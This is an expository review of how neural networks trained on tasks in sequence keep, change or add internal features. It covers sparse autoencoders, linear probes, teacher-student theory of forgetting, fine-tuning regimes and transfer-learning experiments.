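# Reused and newly added features in neural networks that learn tasks in sequence

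## What counts as a reused feature, and what counts as a new one?

An artificial neural network is a computer model that passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers, each of which transforms one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that control these transformations, until its outputs fit a set of examples. In continual learning, a network learns several tasks one after another. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network on new data, is a sequence of two tasks. For example, a developer might take a language model trained on general text and train it further on conversations so that it works as a chatbot. Networks trained in sequence are prone to catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones.

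A fall in accuracy doesn't show what went wrong inside the network. While learning a second task, the network may have kept and reused what it learned for the first, altered it, overwritten it, or added something new alongside it. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of forgetting at the level of whole tasks or layers overlook these differences, and they propose describing individual features instead.

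### Features, representations and readouts

A feature is a pattern in the input that a network encodes, such as a curved edge in an image or the presence of Arabic in a text, but researchers disagree about what else the word covers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several uses, including single neurons (the individual numbers in a layer), directions in the space of a layer's activity, and nodes in the small subnetworks that explain a behaviour. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried several definitions and found fault with all of them. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, because it includes "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features. Counting only concepts that people understand would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that a network might pick up before anyone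 has described it. They settled loosely on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a feature must both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the model does. The causal requirement is awkward when comparing a network before and after training, because training can change what the network encodes without changing what it uses, or the reverse. For this comparison, it is better to count anything a layer encodes as a feature and to consider separately whether the network uses it. None of these definitions is very precise mathematically, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes. Deep learning theory defines feature learning precisely, as a change during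 training in a function of the network's gradients, but that definition gives little idea of which patterns the network has learned.

The usual working model treats features as directions. If a layer has d neurons, its activation for an input x is a list of d numbers, or a point in a d-dimensional space. The layer's representation is the collection of such activations over many inputs. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each activation is a weighted sum:

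h(x) = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ

Here f₁(x) measures how strongly the first pattern is present in x, and v₁, its feature vector, gives the direction and strength with which the layer encodes that pattern. The pattern may be a very complicated function of the pixels or words. Only the last step, from the f values to the activation, is linear. The hypothesis has exceptions. For example, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can describe.

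A readout is the computation that later layers use to extract a feature from a layer's activations. The simplest readout is a vector r whose dot product with the activation approximates f. Such readouts are exact when all the feature vectors are orthogonal, but a d-dimensional space can hold at most d orthogonal vectors.

Networks can encode more features than that if they let the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present in most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping features interfere with each other, because a readout for one also picks up part of any other that is active. There is little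 interference if few features are active at once. Superposition is a widely held hypothesis about large language models, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis.

When researchers can name a pattern in advance, they usually look for it with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen activations to test whether the pattern can be read from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they measure each layer without affecting the network. But a probe needs labelled examples, and nobody has a full list of the patterns that a network encodes.

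### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers who want to find unnamed features often turn to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation h into a longer list z of m numbers, with m larger than d:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

The matrix E and the vector b are learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

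ĥ = Wz + c

Training chooses E, b, W and c to minimise a loss, averaged over many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in z, which pushes most of its entries to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W, its decoder vector, is an estimate of a feature vector. Designers usually fix these columns at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making z small and W large, without making z any sparser. A common variant, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of z.

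To interpret a latent, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most. Early work on a small language model found latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. A latent is meant to represent a feature, but the loss doesn't guarantee that it does. The loss rewards accurate and economical reconstruction of the activation, and has no term for how the network then uses that activation.

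### What a further task can do to a feature

If later training leaves a feature's vector unchanged, the feature is kept. Masip and colleagues break other changes to the vector down into rotation, which alters its direction, and scaling, which alters its length. They call a loss of length fading. If the vector shrinks to zero, no readout can recover the feature from that layer. Rotation can also turn one feature's vector towards another's, which reduces each feature's allocated capacity, the share of the layer it has to itself. If a feature's vector moves but its readout does not change, the network reads the feature badly, but the information is still in the layer and retraining the readout can repair the fault.

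Training can also recombine features, as when a network that encoded stripes and orange fur separately comes to encode "tiger" along a direction between the two. It can put an old feature to a new use without changing it. For example, a network can use an edge detector learned for digits to classify letters, so that only the readout is new. Larger components can be repurposed in a similar way within a single training run. Barez and colleagues describe induction heads, which let a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, turning into components that help the model learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Training can also add a feature in a direction that the layer was not using.

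These outcomes can be hard to tell apart even in a layer with three neurons. Suppose that before the second task, the layer encodes two features, A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0), and leaves the third dimension unused. After the second task, it encodes four features. The table compares each of the four with A and B by cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

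| Feature vector after training | What happened | Length | Cosine with nearest old feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0, 0) | kept | 1 | 1 |
| B = (0, 0.5, 0) | faded | 0.5 | 1 |
| D = (0.71, 0.71, 0) | recombination of A and B | 1 | 0.71 |
| N = (0, 0, 1) | newly added | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who counts a feature as old only if its cosine with A or B reaches 0.8 would call both D and N new, even though D lies in the plane of A and B and N is perpendicular to it. With a cut-off of 0.7, D counts as old, but it matches A and B equally well and is neither. No cut-off describes D correctly, because each comparison uses only one old feature. Comparing each vector with the whole plane works better here. Subtracting 0.71A + 0.71B from D leaves nothing, whereas no combination of A and B accounts for any part of N.

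Cosine also misses the change in B, because it ignores length. A readout tuned before the second task, r = (0, 1, 0), now returns half of B's former value. Doubling the readout restores B but also adds 1.42 times D's value. No linear readout can return zero for both A and D and still respond to B, because all three lie in one plane. A has not moved, but it is also harder to read than before, because its old readout now returns A's value plus 0.71 times D's. The layer is now in superposition, with four features in three dimensions.

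Suppose instead that training had rotated the whole layer so that A lay along (0, 0, 1), and the next layer's weights had rotated to match. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a paired change leaves the model's behaviour identical, at least in layers where no operation treats neurons individually. The rotated A would have a cosine of zero with both old features, like N, so a researcher would have to check which inputs activate the direction to tell the two apart.

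### Three tests of presence

Better geometry still leaves open what "new" means. A layer normally computes a fixed function of the input, so it cannot add information about the input. Alain and Bengio cite the formal version, the data processing inequality: if Y is computed from X, and Z from Y alone, then Z can share no more information with X than Y does. This limit still holds after training on another task, so if N encodes whiskers, the information about them was already in the photograph's pixels.

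Training can change where the information is preserved and in what form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of computer code that contains at least as much information, where only the photograph would make a person run. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probes on the raw input misclassified 99% of the validation images and probes on the last block they tested misclassified 31%, even though the deeper layer can hold no more information than the input.

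Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the idea exact by measuring only the information that a restricted set of functions can extract. Computation can create usable information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) gives the example of an encrypted text, which keeps all its information but is useless to a model that cannot decrypt it. For a layer in the middle of a network, the relevant functions are those the later layers can compute, and *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) defines usable information this way.

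A feature can therefore be new in three senses. It is newly encoded at a layer if the layer used to discard the pattern and now preserves it. A layer preserves a pattern if some decoder, however complicated, can predict the pattern from the activations better than a guess made without them. A feature is newly readable if a linear probe used to fail to predict it and now succeeds. It is newly used if interfering with it now changes the network's output and previously did not. Researchers can interfere by deleting the feature's direction from the activation or by replacing its value with the value from another input.

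These tests can disagree, as Shi and colleagues show with a small example. A single neuron stores two features, each either 0 or 1, as h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU does far better, because it takes the positive part of h as f₁ and the negative part as f₂, and errs only when both features are present. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent, since the next layer may be able to read it.

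A high probe score is equally poor evidence that a network uses a feature. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on images of handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Interventions can also miss features that a network uses. Barez and colleagues caution that if deleting a direction changes nothing, the network may still use the information through a redundant copy elsewhere.

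A feature is most clearly reused if a probe could detect it before the network learned the new task and the network uses it for that task afterwards. A feature is most clearly new if no decoder could find it in the layer before, a probe can detect it now, and it affects performance on the new task. Many cases in practice fall between these two. For example, a pattern that was always encoded but has only now become linearly readable is new according to a linear probe, but not according to a nonlinear decoder that could already find it. A count of new features therefore means little without the layer, test and threshold used.

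### Artefacts and side effects

Even with the test fixed, an apparently new feature may be a measurement artefact, which is a difference between the models that the comparison method produced. It may also be a training side effect, which is a real change in the network that does not serve the new task.

The vector D could easily be an artefact. Suppose the network encodes only A and B, and both are often present together at full strength, which gives the activation (1, 1, 0). A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct this activation perfectly with one latent along A and another along B, or with a single latent along D. The sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 with two latents and about 1.41 with one, so the loss is lower with D. Shi and colleagues also describe this preference for combinations. If A and B rarely occur together in the first task's data but often do in the second's, an autoencoder trained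 afterwards may well contain a "new" latent although the network encodes nothing new.

A latent can also lack a match by chance. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random starting points. For 94% of the latents in one dictionary, the other contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. The remaining 6% had no match, even though no fine-tuning had taken place. Crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two or more models at once, can also wrongly assign a latent to one model alone. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a feature that fine-tuning added from one that it only rotated.

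Side effects need a different remedy, because better measurement would only confirm that they exist. One source is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Masip and colleagues show in a simplified model that a new task's examples don't change a feature that plays no part in the task, but weight decay still makes the feature fade. B could have lost half its length this way, with no benefit to the second task. Masip and colleagues also find that a feature that is active during the new task but uninformative about it can receive updates that serve no purpose. The natural check is to reverse the change and see whether performance on the new task suffers, although redundant copies can mask the result here too.

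Both problems can affect the same feature. If updates that serve no purpose rotate an old feature vector by 40 degrees, its cosine similarity with its original direction drops to 0.77, and a cut-off of 0.8 counts it as new.

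## When does a network reuse old features, and when does it build new ones?

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on the current examples. It has no mechanism for preserving old features. Whether a second task changes old features or uses spare capacity depends on how the two tasks are related and on the network's weights when the second task starts. In most real networks, nobody knows which features the tasks require, so researchers have studied the question in small networks where they can choose the features.

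### Reusing a node or activating a spare one

In 2021, Ramasesh and colleagues found that forgetting in several kinds of network is worst when two tasks are moderately similar, rather than when they have the least in common. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022).

They used a teacher-student set-up, in which a fixed network (the teacher) labels random inputs and a second network (the student) learns to reproduce the labels. Each of their teachers had a single hidden node, a neuron between the input and the output:

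y = v g(w·x/√D)

Here x is a list of D random numbers, w is a list of D weights, g is a nonlinear function and v is an output weight. The vector w acts as the task's single feature, because the label depends on x only through w·x. The student had two hidden nodes, enough to learn both teachers perfectly with one node for each. It learned from the first teacher and then the second, using the same hidden nodes for both tasks but a separate set of output weights, called a head, for each.

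Lee and colleagues varied task similarity by changing the angle between the two teachers' weight vectors. They measured similarity with V, which is in effect the cosine of that angle. V is 1 when the teachers have the same feature and 0 when their features are orthogonal. When D is very large, a small set of equations describes the average course of training, and the solutions to these equations matched simulations.

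By the end of the first task, one student node pointed almost exactly along the first teacher's vector and the other was nearly inactive. The student could then learn the second teacher by rotating the node it had already used, by activating the spare one, or by doing some of both. Lee and colleagues call the first option node reuse. This is a looser sense of reuse than applying an unchanged feature to a new task, because the node may rotate, which makes the old head's outputs wrong.

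With identical teachers, the used node moved briefly and then returned to its old position, while the spare node stayed largely inactive. With orthogonal teachers, the used node barely moved and the spare node learned the new feature. Neither case did much lasting damage to the student's solution to the first task. At intermediate similarity, the student spoiled that solution by turning the used node part of the way towards the second teacher and using the spare node to learn the rest.

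Two opposing trends produce the peak. Just after the switch, the used node moved faster the more similar the teachers were. But the damage from reusing it completely was greatest for orthogonal teachers and fell as similarity rose. A simplified calculation shows how these combine. Suppose that g is linear, the teachers' vectors a and b have length one, and the used node moves a fraction V of the way from a to b. Half the mean squared error on the first task is then

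½‖V(b − a)‖² = V²(1 − V)

which is zero at V = 0 and V = 1 and greatest at V = 2/3. The fraction V is only an illustrative guess, but any movement that grows with similarity and starts from zero gives a curve of this general kind.

Lee and colleagues also looked for the trade-off in a two-layer network that classified small pictures of clothing. They varied the second task's similarity to the first by blending the first task's images and labels with those of another data set. They had no teacher vectors to compare, so they silenced each node in turn and measured how much the error rose. Performance on the first task depended mostly on one or two of the eight nodes, and these nodes generally mattered more to the second task when the two tasks were more similar. This is weaker evidence than the teacher-student result because blending changes the inputs as well as the labels, and a node that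 matters to both tasks may have kept its feature or changed it.

Even replay, which mixes examples from the old task into training on the new one, did not remove the difficulty in the teacher-student model. At intermediate similarity, where the old feature was only partly useful, a student that continued from its solution to the first task did worse on both tasks than one trained on the same mixture from random weights.

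### The effect of the starting weights

This explanation works only if the first task leaves one node specialised and another spare. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that whether this happens depends on the student's weights before any training.

They first analysed a linear network with two hidden nodes. Each node forms a separate pathway from input to output, with a vector of input weights w and one output weight h. Under gradient descent with very small steps, h² and w·w change by the same amount, so the imbalance between them, λ = h² − w·w, stays constant throughout training. For standardised inputs, the speed of learning depends on √(4s² + λ²), where s measures how strongly the inputs and outputs are correlated. A pathway with a larger imbalance therefore learns faster, and as it learns, it leaves less error for the other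 pathway to correct. If it finishes before the slower pathway has learned much, only one node learns the task.

Jarvis and colleagues then returned to nonlinear students with two nodes. They set the initial output weights to r cos θ and r sin θ, so that only one node had a nonzero output weight at θ = 0 and the two weights were equal at θ = π/4. The asymmetry between these weights affected specialisation more than anything else they varied, although the overall size of the weights also mattered. Earlier work had attributed specialisation to the activation function, reporting that networks specialised with sigmoidal functions but not with ReLU. By choosing the initial weights, Jarvis and colleagues trained a ReLU network that specialised and a sigmoidal one that did not.

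When both nodes encode the first teacher's feature redundantly, neither is spare, so the second task changes both. Forgetting then falls steadily as the tasks become more similar, which is what people had traditionally assumed. Jarvis and colleagues report that a large, lopsided initial head for the second task can also remove the peak, even after the student has specialised, because it pushes training towards reuse. However, the figure caption describes that run as unspecialised, so it is less clear that the peak disappears after specialisation. A task built from handwritten digits gave qualitatively similar results. The peak at intermediate similarity is therefore one of at least two possible patterns, and a researcher can't predict which one a network will follow without knowing whether it has specialised.

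Specialisation also affects how well elastic weight consolidation (EWC) works. EWC penalises changes to weights in proportion to their importance for the old task. In a specialised student, a moderate penalty kept the used node fixed and left the spare one free to change, and the student did well on both tasks. In an unspecialised student, the nodes were equally important for the old task, so a strong penalty blocked new learning and a weak one allowed forgetting.

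Task similarity also has two parts, the similarity of the input features and the similarity of the readouts. Lee and colleagues gave each task its own head, so their two tasks could not require conflicting readouts of the same feature. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* (2024) separates the two kinds of similarity in a linear teacher-student model. Similar features with different readouts were catastrophic for both transfer and retention, while different features with similar readouts did relatively little harm.

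### When a new task needs only some of the old features

In Lee and colleagues' main model, each task has one feature, and the second is more or less like the first. Fine-tuning usually involves many features, some of which the network already has. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derived how well a simple network generalises in that case. They used a diagonal linear network, in which each of the D input numbers has its own path to the output. Without a technical division into positive and negative paths, it computes

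f(x) = w₁v₁x₁ + w₂v₂x₂ + … + w_D v_D x_D

A feature here is one input dimension, and the coefficient β = wv measures how heavily the network relies on it. The network computes only linear functions, but it learns differently from an ordinary regression because training adjusts w and v separately.

Three numbers describe the tasks: the fractions of dimensions that matter in pretraining (the first stage of training), in both stages, and only in fine-tuning. In many comparisons, pretraining used a tenth of the dimensions, and fine-tuning used either the same dimensions or an equal number of different ones.

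Three more numbers describe the starting weights. The absolute scale, c = w² + v², is their overall size before pretraining. The relative scale, λ = (w² − v²)/c, runs from −1, where all the weight is in the output layer, to 1, where it is all in the first layer. (Jarvis and colleagues use λ for a difference taken in the opposite order.) The third number, γ, is the size of the output weights when they are reset after pretraining.

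There are fewer fine-tuning examples than dimensions, so many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. Anguita and colleagues proved that training selects the set with the lowest total penalty, with one penalty for each dimension. The penalty depends on a quantity k. When c is very small, their formula for k reduces to

√k ≈ 2(1 + λ)|β| + γ²

where β is the dimension's coefficient after pretraining. A larger k makes a dimension cheaper to use, so the network prefers dimensions that it relied on before. If λ is close to −1, the term with β vanishes and so does this preference. If γ is large, it swamps that term. The form of the penalty also varies. When k is small, the penalty is roughly proportional to the size of the new coefficient, which favours solutions with few dimensions. When k is large, it is roughly proportional to the square, which favours spreading the work over many.

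The theory therefore has four regimes. Researchers call training "rich" when it changes a network's features substantially and "lazy" when it mostly recombines features that stay nearly fixed.

| Regime | Starting weights | What fine-tuning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | λ near −1, γ near 0 | a few dimensions, whether old or new |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | c near 0, λ near 1 | old dimensions, with little adaptation |
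| Lazy, independent of pretraining | very large c or γ | many dimensions, with no benefit from pretraining |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | intermediate λ, small c and γ | old dimensions, but only a few of them |

A network's preferences for old features and for few features cannot both be at their strongest. Anguita and colleagues score dependence on pretraining from −1 (full) to 0 (none), and preference for few features from 1 (full) to 2 (none). They prove that the two scores add up to at least 1, so a network that depends fully on pretraining has no preference for few features.

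The best regime depends on the new task. Lowering λ made generalisation worse when fine-tuning needed all the old dimensions, but improved it when fine-tuning needed only a tenth of them, because the network could more easily ignore the rest. Even with complete overlap, lowering λ could help if pretraining had used too little data, because fine-tuning could then correct badly learned features. These results come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with them.

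When fine-tuning adds a dimension in this model, the network starts to use a dimension that its hidden layer already encoded. The dimension's first-layer weight may be tiny after pretraining, but a decoder could still recover the input from the hidden layer unless that weight is exactly zero.

The formulas and the trade-off hold only for diagonal linear networks. Anguita and colleagues tested the general predictions on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in a set of small photographs, fine-tuned it on the other two, and repeated this with 50 random choices of classes. Shrinking the initial weights of the earlier layers relative to the last ones improved generalisation, as the theory predicts for a lower λ, although the order of the individual settings was not always consistent. Fine-tuning also compressed the final layer's representation into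 fewer dimensions, most of which it shared with the pretrained representation. The rich, pretraining-dependent regime should produce this result, but other processes could too, because the researchers did not control how many features the classes shared.

### Learning one missing feature

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, consider a network that has to find the direction of a new feature as well as decide how much to use it. Their teacher adds up the outputs of m + 1 hidden nodes:

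y = ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + … + ReLU(wₘ₊₁·x)

The student has the same number of nodes as the teacher. Boursier and Flammarion assume that pretraining has set the student's first m nodes exactly to the teacher's vectors, and that its last node has a random direction and a tiny length. They also assume that the teacher's vectors are orthogonal and of length one, and that each input is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers. The missing feature is almost absent from the hidden layer at the start, because a random direction in 500 dimensions captures on average about 0.2% of the variance of w·x for any particular w.

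The training procedure refits the output weights almost instantly whenever the hidden weights change, and moves the hidden weights slowly. The slow movement protects the old features, but the spare node can still learn a new feature quickly because it starts small. A ReLU node's output is proportional to the length of its weight vector, so a tiny node needs a large output weight to have any effect, and that large weight also magnifies the gradient of the node's hidden weights. A node turns at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its length. Other things being equal, a node of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as a node of length 1. As the spare node's initial length approaches zero, it becomes the only one that moves.

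Boursier and Flammarion proved that the spare node then finds the missing feature with high probability if m is large enough, d is at least of order m², and the number of examples is at least of order d. After a delay proportional to m, the cosine between the node and the missing feature approaches 1 exponentially fast.

The proof tracks two parts of the spare node's direction. The useful part, along the missing feature, grows quickly. The unwanted part, which lies among the old features, grows at a rate of order 1/√m plus its own current size, so it stays small if it starts small. For a random starting direction, its size is about √(m/d), which is at most 1/√m when d is at least m². Boursier and Flammarion also ruled out the spare node's output weight falling to zero, which would stop the node from learning. They showed that this could happen only if the loss rose, and gradient descent in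 very small steps never raises the loss. The output weight starts at only about 1/m, which causes the delay. The last step shows that averages over about d examples are accurate enough for the same argument to work on real samples.

The number of examples needed doesn't depend on how many features the network already has. Learning all m + 1 features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples, so the pretrained features reduce the amount of data needed even though they don't include the new one.

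This guarantee does not cover ordinary fine-tuning, which uses one learning rate for every layer. Boursier and Flammarion compared the methods in a simulation with 20 old features, 500 dimensions and 4,000 examples, without making the features orthogonal. To measure the damage to the old features, they refitted the output weights to the old task and recorded the remaining error. Ordinary fine-tuning fitted the training data almost perfectly, but it distorted the old features and generalised poorly. Training only the output weights preserved the old features but could not learn the missing one. The two-timescale method and a penalty on moving the hidden weights each learned the missing feature with almost no distortion of the old ones, but took longer to reach their best results. A further simulation that started from an actually pretrained student gave consistent results. The theorem covers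 only a single new feature in a two-layer network, and no comparable guarantee covers a language model.

### What earlier tasks leave available

The theories specify which features a network has after the first task. In trained networks, those features depend partly on what the first task required. Xu and Kao (2025) found this in *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition*, using simple pictures of coloured shapes. They trained one small network to distinguish blue circles from red rectangles, which it could do by colour alone. A second network had a third class, red circles, so it also had to learn about shape. Both reached at least 99.5% accuracy.

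Xu and Kao then trained linear probes to distinguish new classes. The two networks did almost equally well when the new classes differed in colour, with 90.83% and 92.67% accuracy. When the classes differed only in shape, the network that had learned from colour alone reached 70.5% and the other reached 87.33%. Features learned on one task can therefore help on a later task, even when the tasks share no classes.

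Xu and Kao take the above-chance score of 70.5% as a sign that the first network had encoded some shape information without needing it. Unlike Alain and Bengio, they did not test an untrained network, so random layers might account for part of the score. The gap was much larger on a task that included pink ellipses (53.17% against 95.5%). Xu and Kao suggest that pink ellipses resemble red circles, so the second network may have reused a mixture of colour and shape rather than a separate feature for either. With so few images and such a small network, the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

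Networks can also reuse whole computations. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) examines recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself. A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern in how that activity changes over time. One example is a ring attractor, a circle of nearly stable states that can store an angle in memory.

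In one experiment, Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on two memory tasks. In the first, it had to respond in the direction of a stimulus it had seen earlier, and in the second, in the opposite direction. They located the states where the network's activity would stay constant, then gradually changed the input that told the network which task to perform. A ring of stable states moved smoothly from its position in one task to its position in the other without breaking up, so both tasks used the same memory. Networks nearly ten times as large, with no noise, still shared motifs, which suggests that a shortage of neurons did not cause the sharing.

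The network learned these two tasks in alternation, so the result doesn't show that a later task will reuse an earlier task's motif. Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks in stages and found that the networks reconfigured old motifs to learn new tasks quickly. According to The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, networks without relevant earlier training struggled with the new task and gave variable results, although some eventually modified their motifs to perform it. Deleting a cluster of neurons impaired only the tasks that relied on that cluster's motifs, which is evidence that the network used the shared motifs.

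### People and networks on the same tasks

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) compared humans and neural networks directly in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). Just over 300 people learned where six plants grew on a circular map in summer and in winter. A fixed rule linked the two locations, such as a 120° clockwise rotation from summer to winter. They then learned a second set of plants whose rule was the same, 30° different or 180° different, and finally took another test on the first set.

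For each participant, Holton and colleagues trained a linear network with two layers of weights on the same plants in the same order, without resetting the weights between tasks. The networks adapted quickly to the 30° change but then applied the new rule to the old plants. After the 180° change, they learned more slowly at first, as if starting again, and returned to the old rule without interference. Their hidden layers encoded similar tasks in the same subspace and the 180° tasks in separate ones.

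Opposite rules interfered so little because they are orthogonal tasks for a linear network. The networks had to output four numbers for each plant, two coordinates for each season. If two rules differ by an angle Δ, the overlap between their spaces of correct outputs, measured as a cosine, is cos(Δ/2), which is 0.97 for 30° and zero for 180°. Networks with ReLU showed the same main effects, so these effects do not depend on strict linearity.

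These results agree with Lee and colleagues' account of reuse, but they do not show the whole curve of forgetting against task similarity. Interference can be measured in only two of the three conditions, because the rule does not change in the third. The results also record how often a learner applied the new rule to the old plants, whereas Lee and colleagues measured the size of the error, and applying the wrong rule to a plant produces an error of only 30° when the rules are similar. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025) comes closer to the full pattern. Its network showed interference when the relevant dimensions of two tasks were similar, but not when they were identical or orthogonal.

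People also learned the second task better when its rule was closer to the first, and they suffered more interference after the 30° change than after the 180° one. But this difference in interference was moderate, about half a standard deviation, whereas the networks switched almost completely. Some participants, whom Holton and colleagues call lumpers, applied one rule across all the plants. They transferred it well to new plants but suffered more interference. Others, the splitters, avoided interference and better remembered what was particular to each plant, but they transferred less and generalised poorly to a plant whose winter location they had never seen.

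Holton and colleagues reproduced the two profiles by training networks in the rich and lazy regimes, which they selected by changing the size of the initial weights. Rich networks encoded the rule that the plants shared and behaved like lumpers, while lazy networks kept the plants more distinct and behaved like splitters. A mixture of the two accounted for the differences between people, but a match in behaviour does not show that human brains use the same representations. It is also unclear whether people who lump on this task would do so on another.

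## What can accuracy, probes and similarity scores show about reuse?

Researchers could choose the features in the small networks of the last section, but they cannot do so in a network trained on photographs or ordinary text, so most studies of such networks have measured the network as a whole. These studies record how much pretraining helps on a new task, score how similar a layer's activations are before and after training, or test what information a probe can extract from the layer.

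### How much pretraining helps

A network that has learned to detect edges, textures and shapes in one set of photographs should not need to learn them again for another. If pretraining makes a network more accurate on a new task, or quicker to learn it, the obvious explanation is that the network reused its features. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) tested this explanation by destroying the features in the new task's images.

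Researchers fine-tuned an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, separately on photographs, clip art, quick line drawings and chest X-rays. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on each set from random weights. Pretraining helped most on the photographs, as the reuse explanation predicts, but it also helped on the drawings and X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet.

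They then cut each image into equal square blocks and shuffled the blocks. The images were 224 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel block left the image intact, while single-pixel blocks left no edges or shapes. In the most extreme version, they also moved the red, green and blue values separately, which preserved only the overall set of pixel values.

Both networks became less accurate as the blocks shrank. The pretrained network's relative advantage also shrank on photographs and clip art, which suggests that part of it had come from reused visual features. The advantage did not shrink on line drawings. Learning speed, measured as average training accuracy over 100 passes through the data, stayed fairly stable for the pretrained network at all block sizes but fell drastically for the other network. Pretraining therefore sped up learning even on images that contained no visual features to reuse.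 But training accuracy also rises when a network memorises its examples, so the pretrained network was not necessarily learning anything that would help it with new images.

Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics of the data. Another of their experiments suggests that where pretraining leaves the weights also matters. They mixed the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions and tested each mixture. Performance stayed about the same if both networks had been fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but dropped if both had been trained from random weights, even the same random weights. Pretraining seems to lead the weights into a basin, a region in which most settings work about equally well. Fine-tuning from an earlier point in pretraining, after the network had reached its final basin, gave the same accuracy on the new task as fine-tuning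 from the fully pretrained weights.

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, tried to separate the value of the features from the value of well-scaled weights. They trained four kinds of network on five sets of medical images, starting from standard random weights, the full ImageNet weights, or matched statistics. With matched statistics, each layer's weights are random numbers with the same mean and variance as the pretrained layer's weights. This keeps the scale of the weights but scrambles every feature. The table gives some of the average scores over five runs.

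| Network and images | Random weights | Matched statistics | Transferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, 3,662 retinal images | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| ResNet-50, the same retinal images | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| DeiT-S, 224,316 chest X-rays | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| ResNet-50, the same chest X-rays | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| ResNet-50, 327,680 images of lymph-node tissue | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

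The retinal scores measure agreement with the correct grade of disease, and the others measure how reliably the network ranks positive cases above negative ones. A perfect score is 1 on both scales. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network such as ResNet-50.

Matched statistics account for less than a fifth of DeiT-S's gain on the retinal images, but nearly all of ResNet-50's very small gain on lymph-node tissue. Matsoukas and colleagues likewise attribute ResNet-50's gain of 0.004 on chest X-rays to matched statistics, but these did slightly worse there than ordinary random weights, so they cannot explain the gain. Overall, transferred weights helped most with small data sets, with images more like those in ImageNet, and in transformers.

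Matsoukas and colleagues also transferred only the first few blocks of a pretrained network and initialized the rest with random weights that matched the pretrained weights' statistics. On large data sets, the number of transferred blocks made little difference to how well convolutional networks performed, but on small data sets each additional block helped a little. The transformers relied mainly on their early blocks.

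The performance gap between transferred weights and random weights with the same mean and variance in each layer is much better evidence of reuse than the total benefit of pretraining, but it is still indirect. The gap includes the benefit of any other useful property of the weights' arrangement, whether or not that property is a feature. The network may also have started from an old feature and changed it, as in Lee and colleagues' node reuse.

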